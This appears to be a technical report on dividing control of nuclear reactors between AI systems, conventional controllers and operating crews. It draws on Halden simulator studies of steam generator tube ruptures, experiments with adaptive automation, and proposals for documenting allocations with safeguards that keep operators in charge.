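To depressurize the reactor, the crews spray cooler water into the pressurizer and then open its relief valve, while monitoring three conditions for stopping. The pressure falls fast, and five crews in the plain version and seven in the masked version stopped before reactor pressure fell below the pressure in the damaged steam generator. Most of these crews stopped only slightly too high, but one stopped 15.7 bar too high, and nobody in the crew corrected the error.

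**Ending injection.** All 14 crews managed this in the plain version. Closing the four valves took them 20 seconds on average.

One crew exceeded the 20-minute limit for isolation in the plain version, and seven exceeded the 25-minute limit in the masked version. The slowest took 45 minutes. These limits were based on what instructors expect of a crew, not on the point at which the core would be damaged, and every crew did isolate the right steam generator. Delays still matter because the damaged generator keeps filling. In the masked version, it was full for six crews by the cooldown step.

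### The same accident with an AI that acts

Today the crew diagnoses the rupture and operates nearly all the valves. Suppose instead that an AI system diagnoses the rupture and carries out blocks of steps after the operator approves them.

| Step | Today | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Crew or protection system | No change |
| Diagnosis | Crew, using the procedure and its own knowledge | AI names the damaged steam generator and lists the evidence, and the crew checks it |
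| Isolation | Crew closes valves and phones workers in the plant | AI closes the control room valves after approval, and workers do the rest |
| Cooldown | Crew chooses a steam path and opens it | AI opens it within pressure limits, and the crew monitors |
| Depressurization | Crew opens the spray and relief valves and watches three stopping conditions | AI stops at the right condition, and the crew confirms the pressure |
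| Ending injection | Crew decides and acts | Crew decides and acts, with a list of conditions from the AI |

The crew keeps the last step, stopping the pumps, because doing it too soon led to the damage at Three Mile Island and because the crews at Halden did it quickly and correctly. Depressurization is a better candidate for automation, since it requires watching several fast-changing values and stopping at the right moment. A conventional program with the three stopping conditions could also do this, so the designers should ask what a learned system would add.

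Based on the crew times, an AI that only diagnoses could provide most of the benefit without any control over valves. Cutting diagnosis time in the masked version to that of the plain version would save 14 minutes. Isolating the damaged steam generator instantly would save at most about 6 minutes in the masked version, and less in practice because people still have to do the work out in the plant.

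It might not be able to do so in the masked version, because a model trained mostly on plain ruptures may rely on radiation readings, as the crews did. Developers would have to include ruptures without those readings in both training and testing. The Halden study had no AI, so it can't show how crews would respond to one.

An AI that follows procedures literally would also repeat their weaknesses. According to the NRC, the cooldown step told crews to release steam at maximum but didn't warn them that the steam lines could close automatically. An AI following that step would trigger the closure whenever the pressure difference was large enough. Another step requires crews to judge whether the reactor pressure is stable or increasing, but doesn't give a period over which to measure it. Several crews saw the pressure falling, attributed it to the cooling in progress and went on as if it were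 stable. Programmers would have to decide in advance what period to use and which causes to discount, decisions that the procedure leaves to people.

#### A valve that was not closed

The masked version ended with a test involving a failed instrument. After depressurization, the pressurizer's relief valve stayed about 6 percent open. The crews could stop the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe.

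Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the relief valve open. All of them ordered the block valve closed within 3 minutes, five of them within 30 seconds. The other seven crews had an indicator that wrongly showed the valve closed, and all of them missed the 5-minute limit. The fastest took 5 minutes and 53 seconds, and three took between 18 and 33 minutes. The remaining three never gave the order, although two of them turned fairly soon to a procedure for a further leak.

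Five minutes was a demanding limit. The NRC notes that reactor pressure was mostly steady or rising during that time, so the crews had no obvious reason to suspect the valve. The pressure and level in the tank that collects the valve's discharge could have pointed to it, but the crews would have had to look for those readings.

Checking that tank continuously is a promising use for an AI monitor. But the tank also triggers an alarm every time the valve is used normally, so the monitor would have to distinguish a leak from an ordinary discharge. A test that includes only leaks wouldn't show whether it can. The monitor also mustn't assume the indicator is correct, or it will miss the leak for the same reason the crews did.

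### What experimental AI control has shown

Researchers have tested AI control in several plant states, mostly on simulators. Many of these projects use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, such as a score for staying close to a target power.

Researchers at Chosun University in South Korea trained such a controller to raise a simulated reactor from 2 percent to full power. It made the continuous adjustments, while fixed rules handled steps such as starting pumps. They also trained controllers to cool and depressurize a simulated plant after an accident. The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control project (NAMAC), led by North Carolina State University, used neural networks to diagnose a loss of coolant flow in a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor-II and recommend a response.

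The most advanced test on a real reactor took place at PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's press release *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 13, 2026) describes two stages. The team first adjusted the power from Idaho with a conventional digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. The system calculated movements of an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small power fluctuations, and nobody at the reactor moved the rods by hand. The reactor's safety system kept full control throughout.

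*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) appears to describe the same demonstration. The first stage was remote and automatic but used no AI, so neither term by itself implies AI. Idaho National Laboratory's announcement gives no figures comparing the learned model with the control loop, so it doesn't show that AI improved the control.

PUR-1 suits this kind of experiment. It has had a fully digital safety and control system since 2019, according to SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'*, and it doesn't generate electricity. At about 10 kilowatts, it produces roughly 1/300,000 of the heat of a large power reactor. It has no steam generators, so it can't be used to study shrink and swell or a broken tube. Purdue University reports that a learning algorithm was 99 percent accurate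 at predicting changes in how steadily the reactor produces power, but this didn't test whether the algorithm could control the reactor.

PROMETHEUS, the laboratory's project for an AI-driven reactor, is more ambitious and less advanced. The laboratory's director told Congress in January 2026 that AI would design, analyze, manufacture and operate the reactor "with minimal human intervention," according to POWER. Plans announced in February include checking simulations against data from two small reactors in Idaho. One of them, MARVEL, should connect to a local power grid in late 2027 or early 2028. The February announcement did not report that AI had controlled a reactor.

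| Work | Plant state | Simulator or reactor | AI or conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosun power increase | Startup | Simulator | AI, combined with fixed rules |
| Chosun cooldown | After an accident | Simulator | AI |
| NAMAC | Loss of coolant flow | Simulator | AI that recommends actions |
| PUR-1, first stage | Steady power | Reactor | Conventional |
| PUR-1, second stage | Steady power | Reactor, linked to a simulation | AI added to the conventional loop |
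| PROMETHEUS | Normal operation, planned | No control test announced by February 2026 | AI, planned |

The studies in this set use real hardware only for the easiest plant state and simulations for the difficult ones. Developers can't deliberately break a steam generator tube at a power plant, so part of this gap will remain. They could narrow it by running a learned controller during real startups with its output disconnected and comparing its commands with the operators'. This would test the controller on real shrink and swell without risk to the plant, but it wouldn't show how the plant would have responded to the controller's commands.

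### Who declares that the state has changed

If the allocation depends on the plant state, a person or system must decide which state the plant is in. Several agents now share this job. The protection system marks the start of a trip, and nobody disputes it. During startup, operators decide when to switch a controller to automatic. In an accident, the crew works out what has happened and shows its decision by changing procedures.

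When control of equipment depends on the plant's state, whoever declares that state also decides who has control. Suppose the table of seven conditions is in force and the AI identifies the state itself. If it mistakes a disturbance for normal full-power operation, it will keep control of the feedwater valve when it should give it up. A reasonable safeguard is to let the AI declare any change of state that reduces its own authority, but require the crew or an independent signal for any change that increases it. The stop signal from a feedwater pump could also return the valve to the conventional controller without passing through the AI.

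The AI's thresholds for taking over and giving up control should also differ. If both were 20 percent power, small fluctuations around that value could switch control back and forth every few seconds. Designers can have the AI take over at 20 percent as power rises and give up control at 15 percent as it falls.

A single label for the whole plant may also be too coarse. In the masked version at Halden, the plant had both a broken steam pipe and a broken tube, and crews that had found the first were slow to accept the second. Six of the 14 crews turned to the procedure for ending emergency injection before they reached the one for a tube rupture. It is safer to tie each allocation to conditions for that function, such as whether a steam generator's level is rising while its feedwater is shut off. The crew can then protect the function before anyone has identified the accident.

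### When the AI and the crew disagree

The Halden crews worked without AI, but their members disagreed with each other and with the procedure. In one crew, the reactor operator suggested the tube rupture procedure while the supervisor favored ending injection. They discussed it for nearly 7 minutes before the supervisor chose the tube rupture procedure. In a faster crew, the reactor operator also wanted to end injection, but agreed when the assistant operator suggested a rupture. Lois and colleagues conclude that the crews seemed to lack training for cases where their own conclusion conflicts with the procedure. With an AI, crews would also have to reconcile its recommendation with the procedure and their own judgment.

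Following whoever is more cautious doesn't always settle what to do, because each option can carry its own risk. If the crew keeps emergency injection running, it protects the core from losing water, but it also feeds the leak and helps fill the damaged steam generator. Ending injection slows the leak but could leave the core with too little water.

Another rule is that the crew always decides. This settles who has authority, but the crew can still be wrong. In the masked version, most crews took the missing radiation signal seriously as evidence against a rupture, and an AI that correctly reported a rupture would have contradicted that evidence. If operators may dismiss the AI without giving a reason, its diagnosis will help them less the more mistaken they are.

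A better approach is to look for a check whose result depends on who is right. One such check is to shut off all feedwater to the suspect steam generator. If its level keeps rising, the water must be coming from somewhere else, most likely a broken tube. Both crews described above did this. The faster one took the result as evidence of a rupture, while the slower one still couldn't explain the missing radiation. The check is therefore more useful if the AI's display also explains the conflicting evidence. In this case, it would explain that the closed steam valves keep radiation from reaching the detectors.

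While the disagreement lasts, the crew can take actions that are right under either diagnosis. In the plain version, 12 of the 14 crews stopped auxiliary feedwater to the damaged steam generator before they entered the tube rupture procedure. Stopping it is reasonable as long as water covers the tubes and other steam generators are cooling the reactor. Meanwhile, the AI should lose any authority that depends on the disputed state but keep showing its evidence.

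The discussion also needs a deadline based on plant conditions. Suppose the level in the suspect steam generator is 60 percent and rising by 2 points a minute, and the crew wants to isolate the generator before the level reaches 80 percent. That leaves 10 minutes, so if isolation takes 6, the supervisor has 4 minutes to decide. An AI could usefully calculate and display this deadline even if nobody accepts its diagnosis.

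### One crew for several reactors

In small modular reactors, one crew may be responsible for several modules in different states. Stylianos Chatzidakis's laboratory at Purdue University is exploring whether operators could monitor and run advanced reactors remotely, such as a fleet of small ones. Running a fleet this way is still an idea for the future, since the PUR-1 demonstration involved a single reactor.

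The more modules a crew operates, the more often at least one will be in an unusual state. If each module spends 5 percent of its time away from steady full power, independently of the others, the chances are as follows.

| Modules | At least one away from full power | Two or more at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | Not applicable |
| 6 | 26 percent | 3 percent |
| 12 | 46 percent | 12 percent |

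Operators would schedule startups and refueling so that they don't overlap, which lowers the figures for two or more modules. Shared causes raise those figures. A grid failure could disturb every module at once, and if all the modules use the same AI model, the model could make the same wrong diagnosis in each.

During the tube rupture at Halden, a whole crew worked on one reactor for more than half an hour. If the same crew were also responsible for five other modules, its operators couldn't be expected to notice a failed level controller in one of them and take over within 100 seconds. An allocation that relies on the operator as backup in module 2 is therefore valid only while module 1 needs little attention.

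Designers could respond by adding the condition of the other modules to the allocation table. When one module has an accident, the conventional controllers would hold the others at steady power, and any startup in progress would stop at a safe point. The AI would only monitor the healthy modules and would raise alarms only for faults that can't wait. Giving it more control of those modules would relieve the crew in the short run, but nobody would be free to supervise it. The owner could also call in a second crew, but the design would have to keep the other modules safe without attention until that crew arrived.

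In a plant with several reactor modules, people and software can also act on the wrong module. A request to approve "isolate steam generator 1" is ambiguous if six modules each have a steam generator 1. The request should name the module and show its steam generator level beside those of neighboring modules, and the equipment should reject a command for any module other than the one the operator approved.

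## Changing the allocation while the plant is running

Designers can't write an allocation table for every combination of conditions, such as an accident in one reactor module during a startup in another. Some therefore want the division of work to change during operation, depending on what the crew and the plant need at the time. Discussions of this idea often mix up three arrangements:

- **Fixed allocation by plant state.** Designers decide in advance who does what in each state, as in the earlier table for steam generator level.
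- **Adaptable automation.** The operator changes the machine's share of the work, for example by switching the level controller to automatic before dealing with another alarm.
- **Adaptive automation.** The system changes its own share, for example by taking over the level when it detects that the operator has fallen behind.

Under a fixed allocation, anyone who knows the plant state can look up whether a human or the AI has a given task. An adaptive scheme may also respond to the crew's workload or the AI's confidence, so the same plant state can lead to different allocations on different days. The two are harder to distinguish when only plant events, such as a pump stopping, trigger a change.

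*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research letter for the NRC (RIL 2020-05), uses "adaptive" for both of the last two arrangements. Most of its reactor examples are adaptable. For instance, General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a system for normal operation with three settings: manual, semi-automatic (the system gives guidance and the operator acts) and automatic. The operator chooses the setting, but the system switches to manual by itself after a reactor trip, a turbine trip or another major disturbance. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that the nuclear systems they found all change on the operator's command, which overlooks this automatic switch to manual.

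### The parts of an adaptive scheme

An adaptive scheme needs a measurement that triggers the change. The table lists five candidates. O'Hara and Higgins discuss the first four, and the fifth applies to learned systems.

| Measurement | Reactor example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | A feedwater pump stops | It doesn't show how busy the crew is |
| Task load | The number of alarms and procedure steps waiting | The same load may be easy for one crew and hard for another |
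| Performance | The operator lets the water level leave its normal band | Something has to go wrong first |
| Physiological signals | Brain activity or eye movements suggest high workload | The signals change quickly, and talking or moving disturbs them |
| AI confidence | The model's score for its own output falls | A model can be confident and wrong |

Designers can combine several measurements so that one makes up for another's weakness. O'Hara and Higgins found some support for this, but not enough to recommend a particular combination.

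The scheme also needs to define the threshold value that triggers a change and what is transferred. It can transfer a whole task, such as control of the feedwater valve, or part of one, such as moving the valve while the operator still chooses the target level. It can also change the task itself. In an experiment by Wilson and Russell (2007), people searched for targets with four simulated drones, and when their workload rose, the system slowed the action to give them more time. A reactor's control system could similarly pause a power increase until the crew catches up.

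Operators need to know that a change is coming, why, and whether it has happened. In the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco, the pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling the airspeed. The autothrottle was in "hold" mode, so neither the pilots nor the automation was controlling the airspeed.

Finally, the designers have to decide who may refuse a change. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) suggest that operators will accept a machine doing what they failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. This fits a driving experiment by Itoh and Inagaki (2014), in which a system that overrode the steering wheel prevented collisions better than warnings did, but drivers rated it lower. In a control room, an operator may also need to refuse work that the machine is handing back, so the designers have to specify which agent controls the valve after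 a refusal.

### Why a single threshold makes control switch back and forth

Suppose an AI water-level controller gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 every 10 seconds. It controls the feedwater valve when the score is above 80, and the operator controls the valve below 80. During a slow power change, the score averages 80 and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points.

If each reading is independent of the last, it has an even chance of falling on the other side of the threshold. Control then changes hands on half of the 360 readings in an hour. In general,

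switches per hour = readings per hour × probability that a reading crosses the threshold in force.

With two thresholds, as in the earlier example based on reactor power, the AI might give up control below 75 and regain it only above 85. Each threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from the average, so only 0.62 percent of readings cross it. A minimum holding time instead blocks any new switch for a set period.

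| Rule | Switches per hour |
|---|---|
| One threshold at 80 | 180 |
| One threshold and a 10-minute holding time | Just under 6 |
| Two thresholds, 75 and 85 | About 2 |
| Two thresholds and a 10-minute holding time | Between 1 and 2 |

Moving the thresholds to 72 and 88 would reduce switching to about once every 88 hours. Real scores tend to drift instead of varying independently, so designers would need plant data to choose the gap between the thresholds.

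A wider gap between the two thresholds can delay a transfer that the plant needs. If the score falls from 80 by 1 point every 10 seconds after a pump stops, it takes 50 seconds to reach 75, which is half the time before the reactor trips. Designers should therefore set the lower threshold according to how soon the AI must give up control, and create the gap by raising the upper one, although the AI will then spend more time out of service. For the same reason, a holding time should stop the AI from regaining control, but should never stop it from giving up control or prevent the operator from taking over.

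O'Hara and Higgins found very little research on how to choose thresholds and none that gives a minimum holding time. They suggest drawing on methods for "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off as a reading hovers around its limit. Taylor and colleagues (2013) propose a short delay to confirm that the new condition will last. A 20-second delay would be harmless during a slow sensor drift, but after the loss of a pump it would take up a fifth of the time available.

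### What the experiments found

Knee and Schryver (1989), in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, found little research on allocations that change during operation. By 2020, O'Hara and Higgins had described about two dozen experiments in which automation changed during a task. They concluded that adaptive automation generally improves performance but has mixed effects on situation awareness and workload.

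Some of the experiments can't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of having any automation. Wilson and Russell, for example, found that adaptive help improved performance by 50 percent, but they compared it only with no help.

Sebok and colleagues (2003) used a better design. One group of students received help with a tracking task when their brain activity showed rising workload. A second group received the same amount of help on the same schedule, regardless of their own workload. A third group received help at random. The first group performed best and reported the lowest workload, which suggests that the timing of the help mattered.

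Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) compared manual work, fixed automation and adaptive automation for students supervising unmanned vehicles. With adaptive automation, the students were best at noticing changes on a map and had the lowest workload. Their situation awareness was better than with manual work but no different than with fixed automation.

Other results support letting the operator decide when to change the allocation. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) found that students performed better and felt more confident, but also had more work, when they chose the level of automation themselves than when their performance triggered the change. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that switching harmed performance when people were already busy, which is when an adaptive scheme is most likely to switch.

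#### Is dynamic allocation better for keeping people in the loop?

According to the NRC staff review *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, the papers on keeping people in the loop favor dynamic allocation. This does not show that dynamic allocation works better in a reactor, because a paper can recommend an approach without testing it.

The experiments that O'Hara and Higgins describe provide a more direct test. Of those that changed the automation during a task, only one, by Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011), simulated a nuclear plant. Graduate students shut down the simulated reactor. The automation changed on a fixed schedule, so it wasn't adaptive in the sense used here. More automation led to better performance and lower workload but poorer situation awareness.

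Most of the other experiments used students and simplified simulations of drones, ground vehicles or air traffic. O'Hara and Higgins point out how little these resemble a control room with a trained crew. The experiments date from 2015 or earlier, so none tested current AI. They support trying dynamic allocation in a nuclear simulator, but they can't show that it is better for licensed crews.

The evidence is thinnest on what happens when automation fails. O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that tested whether changing the allocation helps, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996). People who had not flown professionally monitored simulated aircraft engines. After a period of monitoring by hand, their detection of automation failures improved by about 66 percent. But they got the manual work on a schedule, not in response to their workload or attention, so the result supports scheduled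 manual practice more than it supports an adaptive system.

### Adaptive procedures at Halden

Researchers at Halden are studying adaptive automation in computerized procedures. An engineering standard divides such procedures into three types: those that display text, those that also use live plant data to evaluate steps, and those that can also send commands to equipment. Adaptive procedures belong to the third type because they can carry out steps.

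Bisio and Bloch (2023), in *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested a simple version on a full-scope simulator. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, report that the system carried out most of a standard procedure, handled minor deviations and stopped when a disturbance interfered. Operators valued its help with long routine sequences but tended to take back control in more critical ones. They also liked that it stopped and showed them what it had detected.

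In the first round, most operators checked the system against a paper copy of the procedure, then put the paper aside once the system behaved as expected. In the second round, operators learned the system together beforehand and did not use paper. Fernandes and colleagues take this to mean that trust built up faster. The study did not set out to measure trust, however, and the change could also mean that operators were checking less.

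An earlier simulator test of the AP1000's procedure system, which Fernandes and colleagues also describe, shows why this difference matters. Operators themselves double-checked the steps but still missed some of the system's wrong indications.

Fernandes and colleagues argue that adaptive automation, along with training and more capable systems, offers "the best chance of maintaining high levels of performance, reliability, and safety." Elsewhere they call the benefits of adaptive automation a working hypothesis, which fits the evidence better. They plan to interview operators and suppliers, then build prototypes, probably for emergency procedures.

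They also identify a problem for risk analysts, who normally model an accident as a tree of events. If control could change hands at each of five points in a procedure, each branch can have up to 2⁵ = 32 variants, and the operator's workload and understanding of the plant may differ in each.

### Gaps in the NRC's review guidance

In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes checked whether the NRC's guidance on the design process (NUREG-0711) and on displays and controls (NUREG-0700) is good enough for reviewing adaptive systems. This second letter is numbered RIL 2020-06, although the NRC's list of *Research Information Letters* dates it January 13, 2022.

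| Part of the scheme | What the guidance contains | Verdict of Higgins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for choosing a changing allocation | Only fixed levels of automation | Insufficient |
| The operator's overall role | An assumption that it stays the same | Insufficient |
| Number of possible allocations and how long each lasts | Nothing on the number, and no minimum time | Insufficient |
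| Triggers and thresholds | A general warning that switching can disturb work | Insufficient |
| Telling operators about a change | Notice beforehand, the reason, and confirmation afterwards | Sufficient |
| Refusing a change | Enough notice to override it, but no guidance on the control for doing so | Insufficient |
| Detecting failures | General guidance on degraded equipment | Sufficient |
| Choosing which operator tasks to measure in validation | No account of tasks that change with the allocation | Insufficient |

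The assessment of failure detection seems generous. General guidance covers a controller that stops or loses its data. But an adaptive scheme can also leave the wrong agent in control because a trigger failed to act, or acted when it shouldn't have, while every component appears to work. Reviewers would need to ask how the crew could notice such a failure.

The gap in validation is also serious. If an operator controls the valve in one run and only monitors it in the next, the two runs test different jobs. An average over both could hide poor performance in one, so researchers should report results separately for each allocation and for the minutes around each change.

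### When the AI hands back control at the worst moment

An AI controller that gives up control when its confidence falls may be less cautious than it sounds. Its confidence is most likely to fall when the plant is behaving unusually, and the crew is then likely to be busy already.

Suppose the crew is busy in 2 percent of the hours in a year, and the AI hands back control in 20 percent of those hours but in only 0.1 percent of quiet ones. That makes about 44 handbacks a year, 35 of them in busy hours. A simulator test that included handbacks only during quiet operation would miss the conditions in which 80 percent of them occur.

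Conventional automation already has this problem. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected at high altitude because the airspeed readings had failed. The surprised crew had to fly by hand with the same bad readings, and the crash killed all 228 people on board. The case shows how a handback can go wrong, although it involved neither a reactor nor a confidence score.

Milder signs of the same difficulty have appeared in nuclear control rooms. Fernandes and colleagues describe research with 19 participants across five Nordic control rooms, where operators found it hard to work out what to do when an automatic turbine sequence was interrupted. In the AP1000 test, some participants who lost the procedure system struggled to remember which step they had reached.

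#### Four remedies for the same lost pump

Suppose one of two feedwater pumps stops, and the AI's confidence falls below its threshold 30 seconds later. The crew then has 70 seconds before the reactor trips. With the times used earlier, a typical crew needs 65 seconds to diagnose the problem, decide and act. If another alarm delays the crew by 30 seconds, the response takes 95 seconds and the reactor trips first. The table compares four remedies for this case.

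| Remedy | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | The reactor trips at 100 seconds | The crew gets the problem too late |
| Warn the crew 20 seconds earlier | The reactor still trips, because the crew is 5 seconds too late | More false warnings |
| Switch to a conventional controller that also cuts turbine power | Water flows balance at 50 seconds | It needs valid measurements |
| Hand back only part of the job | Little help, because the lost pump affects every steam generator | Confusion over who controls what |
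| Shut down the reactor automatically | The reactor trips at 30 seconds | Lost production and more work for the crew |

**Earlier warning** works better for slow faults. With the stuck feedwater valve, a warning after 2 minutes leaves 8 minutes for a job that takes a typical crew 6 minutes, so a 30-second delay does no harm. The AI cannot warn early about a pump that stops without prior symptoms.

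**A safe holding action** keeps the plant within its limits until someone is ready to take over. It has to suit the situation. Freezing the valve, for example, would not prevent a trip after the loss of a pump. The holding controller also must not rely on the faulty sensor that lowered the AI's confidence.

**Partial transfer** makes sense when a problem affects only part of the plant. If the AI has low confidence in one of four steam generators, handing back only that one reduces the operator's thinking time from 3 minutes to 45 seconds. But the same bad reading may affect the other three without lowering the AI's confidence in them. The display should show who or what controls each valve, so that no valve is left uncontrolled, as the airspeed was on Flight 214.

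**Automatic shutdown** doesn't depend on the crew being ready, but the crew must still manage the heat that the fuel continues to produce and start the emergency procedure. With 44 handbacks a year, tripping the reactor each time would be unacceptable. A separate shutdown for low AI confidence is worth adding only if the AI could cause harm that the protection system wouldn't detect in time.

For the lost pump, the best arrangement is to give the valve to the conventional controller first and then ask the crew to take over. The transfer to a person should be complete only when an operator accepts it, so that a busy operator can refuse and leave the valve with the conventional controller. Designers have to show how long the controller can keep it, especially where one crew runs several reactors and a grid disturbance could cause handbacks in all of them at once.

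These remedies don't help if the AI is wrong but its confidence stays high, because no handback happens. Signals that don't come from the model, such as the pump's stop signal, should therefore be able to end the AI's control whatever its confidence score.

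## What the allocation record must contain

When control of a feedwater valve can pass between an AI, a conventional controller and an operator within a minute, everyone has to know which of them has it in each case. Designers write this down in the allocation record. Many of its readers, such as an instructor planning next year's training or an engineer replacing a sensor ten years later, weren't there when the team decided. The record must therefore state who or what performs each function in each plant state, why the team chose that allocation, and what would be grounds for reconsidering it.

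### Describing an allocation and justifying it

The allocation record must justify each allocation as well as describe it. "The AI moves the feedwater valve at full power, and the operator monitors it" is only a description, so a reader can't tell from it whether the allocation is a good one. A justification adds the requirement that the agent has to meet, the other agents the team considered, the evidence for the team's choice and the assumptions behind that evidence. A reader who disagrees can then identify the claim they dispute.

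At an existing plant, designers may be tempted to skip the justification because the supplier's equipment comes with an allocation built in. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022), an Idaho National Laboratory report, includes a separate step for this case. If the new equipment already implies an allocation, the team reviews the justification for every function that is reassigned; otherwise, it makes the first allocation itself.

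Designers also have few finished records to learn from. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants* (Kovesdi, 2022) found that little public material shows function allocation in real use, and that most guidance assumes a new plant.

### The KAIST worksheet, filled in

The procedure that Kim and Kim presented in May 2026 includes a blank worksheet in nine parts. The table fills it in with illustrative entries for a learned controller that holds steam generator level at full power, using figures from the earlier level example where available.

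| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Function | Keep enough water in the steam generators to carry away the reactor's heat |
| 2. Subsystem | Main feedwater pumps and valves, level and flow instruments |
| 3. Plant state | Steady operation at 90 to 100 percent power, both feedwater pumps running |
| 4. Basis | No agent mandatory; automation preferred for continuous valve movements |
| 5. Level of automation | "Autonomous" in NUREG-0700, Level 3 in the NRC's AI plan |
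| 6. Control requirement | Level between 45 and 55 percent, never below 25 or above 80 |
| 7. Role of automation, passive system or inherent characteristic | Learned controller moves the valves within fixed limits; conventional controller takes over outside the envelope |
| 8. Operator: primary role | Sets the target level and switches the AI on or off |
| 8. Operator: monitoring role | Every 10 minutes, compares level, flows and valve positions with the values expected at that power |
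| 8. Operator: backup role | Cuts turbine power or moves the valves by hand if neither controller restores the balance |
| 9. Support for the primary role | Shows the permitted range of targets and blocks the AI outside its envelope |
| 9. Support for the monitoring role | Plots each valve's actual position against its expected position |
| 9. Support for the backup role | Shows the time left before the reactor trips |

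Kim and Kim define the monitoring role as watching both the other agents' performance and the plant's condition, so an operator who watches only the water level is performing only part of the role.

Part 4, the basis, is the weakest. Kim and Kim define it as the path the team took through their decision steps. A reader can see from this that the team preferred automation, but not why, and two teams could take the same path for different reasons. The team should add its evidence and the name of whoever made the decision. Part 5 should name the scale as well as the level. Part 7 has a single box for all the machines, so a reader could easily miss that one machine backs up another.

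### Entries that a learned controller adds

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US offer advice on what to document in CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper explicitly isn't a requirement or official guidance. It recommends describing the intended use of an AI system thoroughly, including:

- what the AI is supposed to do;
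- which functions go to the AI and which to people;
- which new functions exist because of the AI;
- how people interact with it;
- whether they can intervene.

The KAIST worksheet has room for most of this, but not for the new functions. Maintaining the model, for example, needs its own worksheet.

Seven further entries cover what a conventional controller's record could leave out or treat briefly. The contents are again illustrative.

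| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | 90 to 100 percent power, both pumps running, power changing by less than 1 percent a minute |
| Data and test basis | Three years of plant records and 300 simulated disturbances, with the failures listed one by one |
| Model version | Version 2.3, which doesn't learn during operation, with its input settings and warning thresholds |
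| Signs of failure | A valve more than 10 points from its expected position, repeated reversals, or old data |
| Action outside the envelope | A pump's stop signal gives the valves to the conventional controller, without passing through the AI |
| Who may change the allocation | Any operator may switch the AI off; only the supervisor may switch it back on; only the plant's engineers may change the envelope |
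| Evidence that the backup works | Calculation only: about 17 percent of crews too late after a valve sticks. Simulator tests still to come |

**Envelope.** The limit on how fast conditions change may need a minimum as well as a maximum. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* describes learned programs that help a conventional controller hold the steam generator's outlet temperature while power changes by 9 to 15 percent a minute. An entry that read "up to 15 percent a minute" would also cover changes slower than 9 percent a minute.

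**Data and tests.** The record must give the conditions of each test along with the result. Peng, Ma and Xia (2024), in *Water level control of nuclear steam generators*, report that their learned controller can return the water level to normal within 200 seconds at low power. At full power, the loss of one pump leaves only 100 seconds before a trip. If the record gave the 200 seconds without the power level, readers could conclude that the controller is too slow to handle a pump loss at full power, which nobody had tested.

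The word "safe" needs the same care. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) presents a controller that learned in a physics-based simulation to handle power reductions of up to 50 percent. Its training included limits on the state of the plant in the form of chance constraints. In general, such a constraint has the form

probability of breaking a limit ≤ *δ*,

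where the developers choose *δ*. During training, the program loses reward for breaking the limit, and the size of the penalty adjusts as it learns. This makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. If *δ* were 0.1 percent for each power change and the plant changed power once a day, a controller that only just met the constraint would break a limit about once every three years. The record should therefore give *δ*, the violation rate in tests, and the separate equipment that enforces the limit.

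**Version.** A test result applies only to the version tested. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that some AI systems keep changing in response to new data, so earlier confirmation of their performance can quickly become obsolete. The simplest solution for a controller with access to valves is to stop it from learning while in service. Its developers can retrain a copy and submit that as a new version.

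**Signs of failure.** CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that operators can memorize the logic of a conventional circuit and see when it misbehaves. They can't do this with a learned controller, so the designers have to list signs of failure that are visible from outside. The Idaho project team asked operators what they would need to see to know whether an automated aid was operating correctly. Operators' answers to a similar question would be a good first draft of this entry.

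The entry for **action outside the envelope** must name the agent that takes over and the condition of the equipment at handover. Peng and colleagues use a learned program to adjust the constants of a conventional controller while it runs. If that program fails, switching it off may leave the conventional controller with bad constants, so the record would have to include a tested set to restore.

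The record must also cover loss of power. In a 1989 letter, the NRC wanted certain Babcock & Wilcox plants to be able to keep their steam generators from boiling dry if the control system lost power, either by starting auxiliary feedwater automatically on low level or by some other means.

**Authority.** Switching the AI back on needs its own rule, because the condition that made an operator switch it off may still exist. The three regulators say designers should decide when and how control can return to the AI.

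**Backup evidence.** According to the same regulators, no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. Confidence may therefore have to come from the equipment and people around the AI, so evidence about them matters more than it does for a conventional controller. In the illustration, this entry shows that nobody has tested the operator's backup role with real crews, so the allocation is provisional until someone does.

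### From the monitoring role to the control room

The operator's monitoring role takes up one line of the worksheet, but five later parts of the design depend on it.

**Task analysis** turns the line into a task with a cue, a duration and an error to avoid. For example, if the operator checks four steam generators every 10 minutes and each takes 20 seconds, the check takes 80 seconds, or about 13 percent of the operator's time.

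**Staffing** depends on that figure. One operator can easily do the check for one reactor, but doing it for six would take 80 percent of the operator's time. The plant would then need more people, less frequent checks or an automatic comparison.

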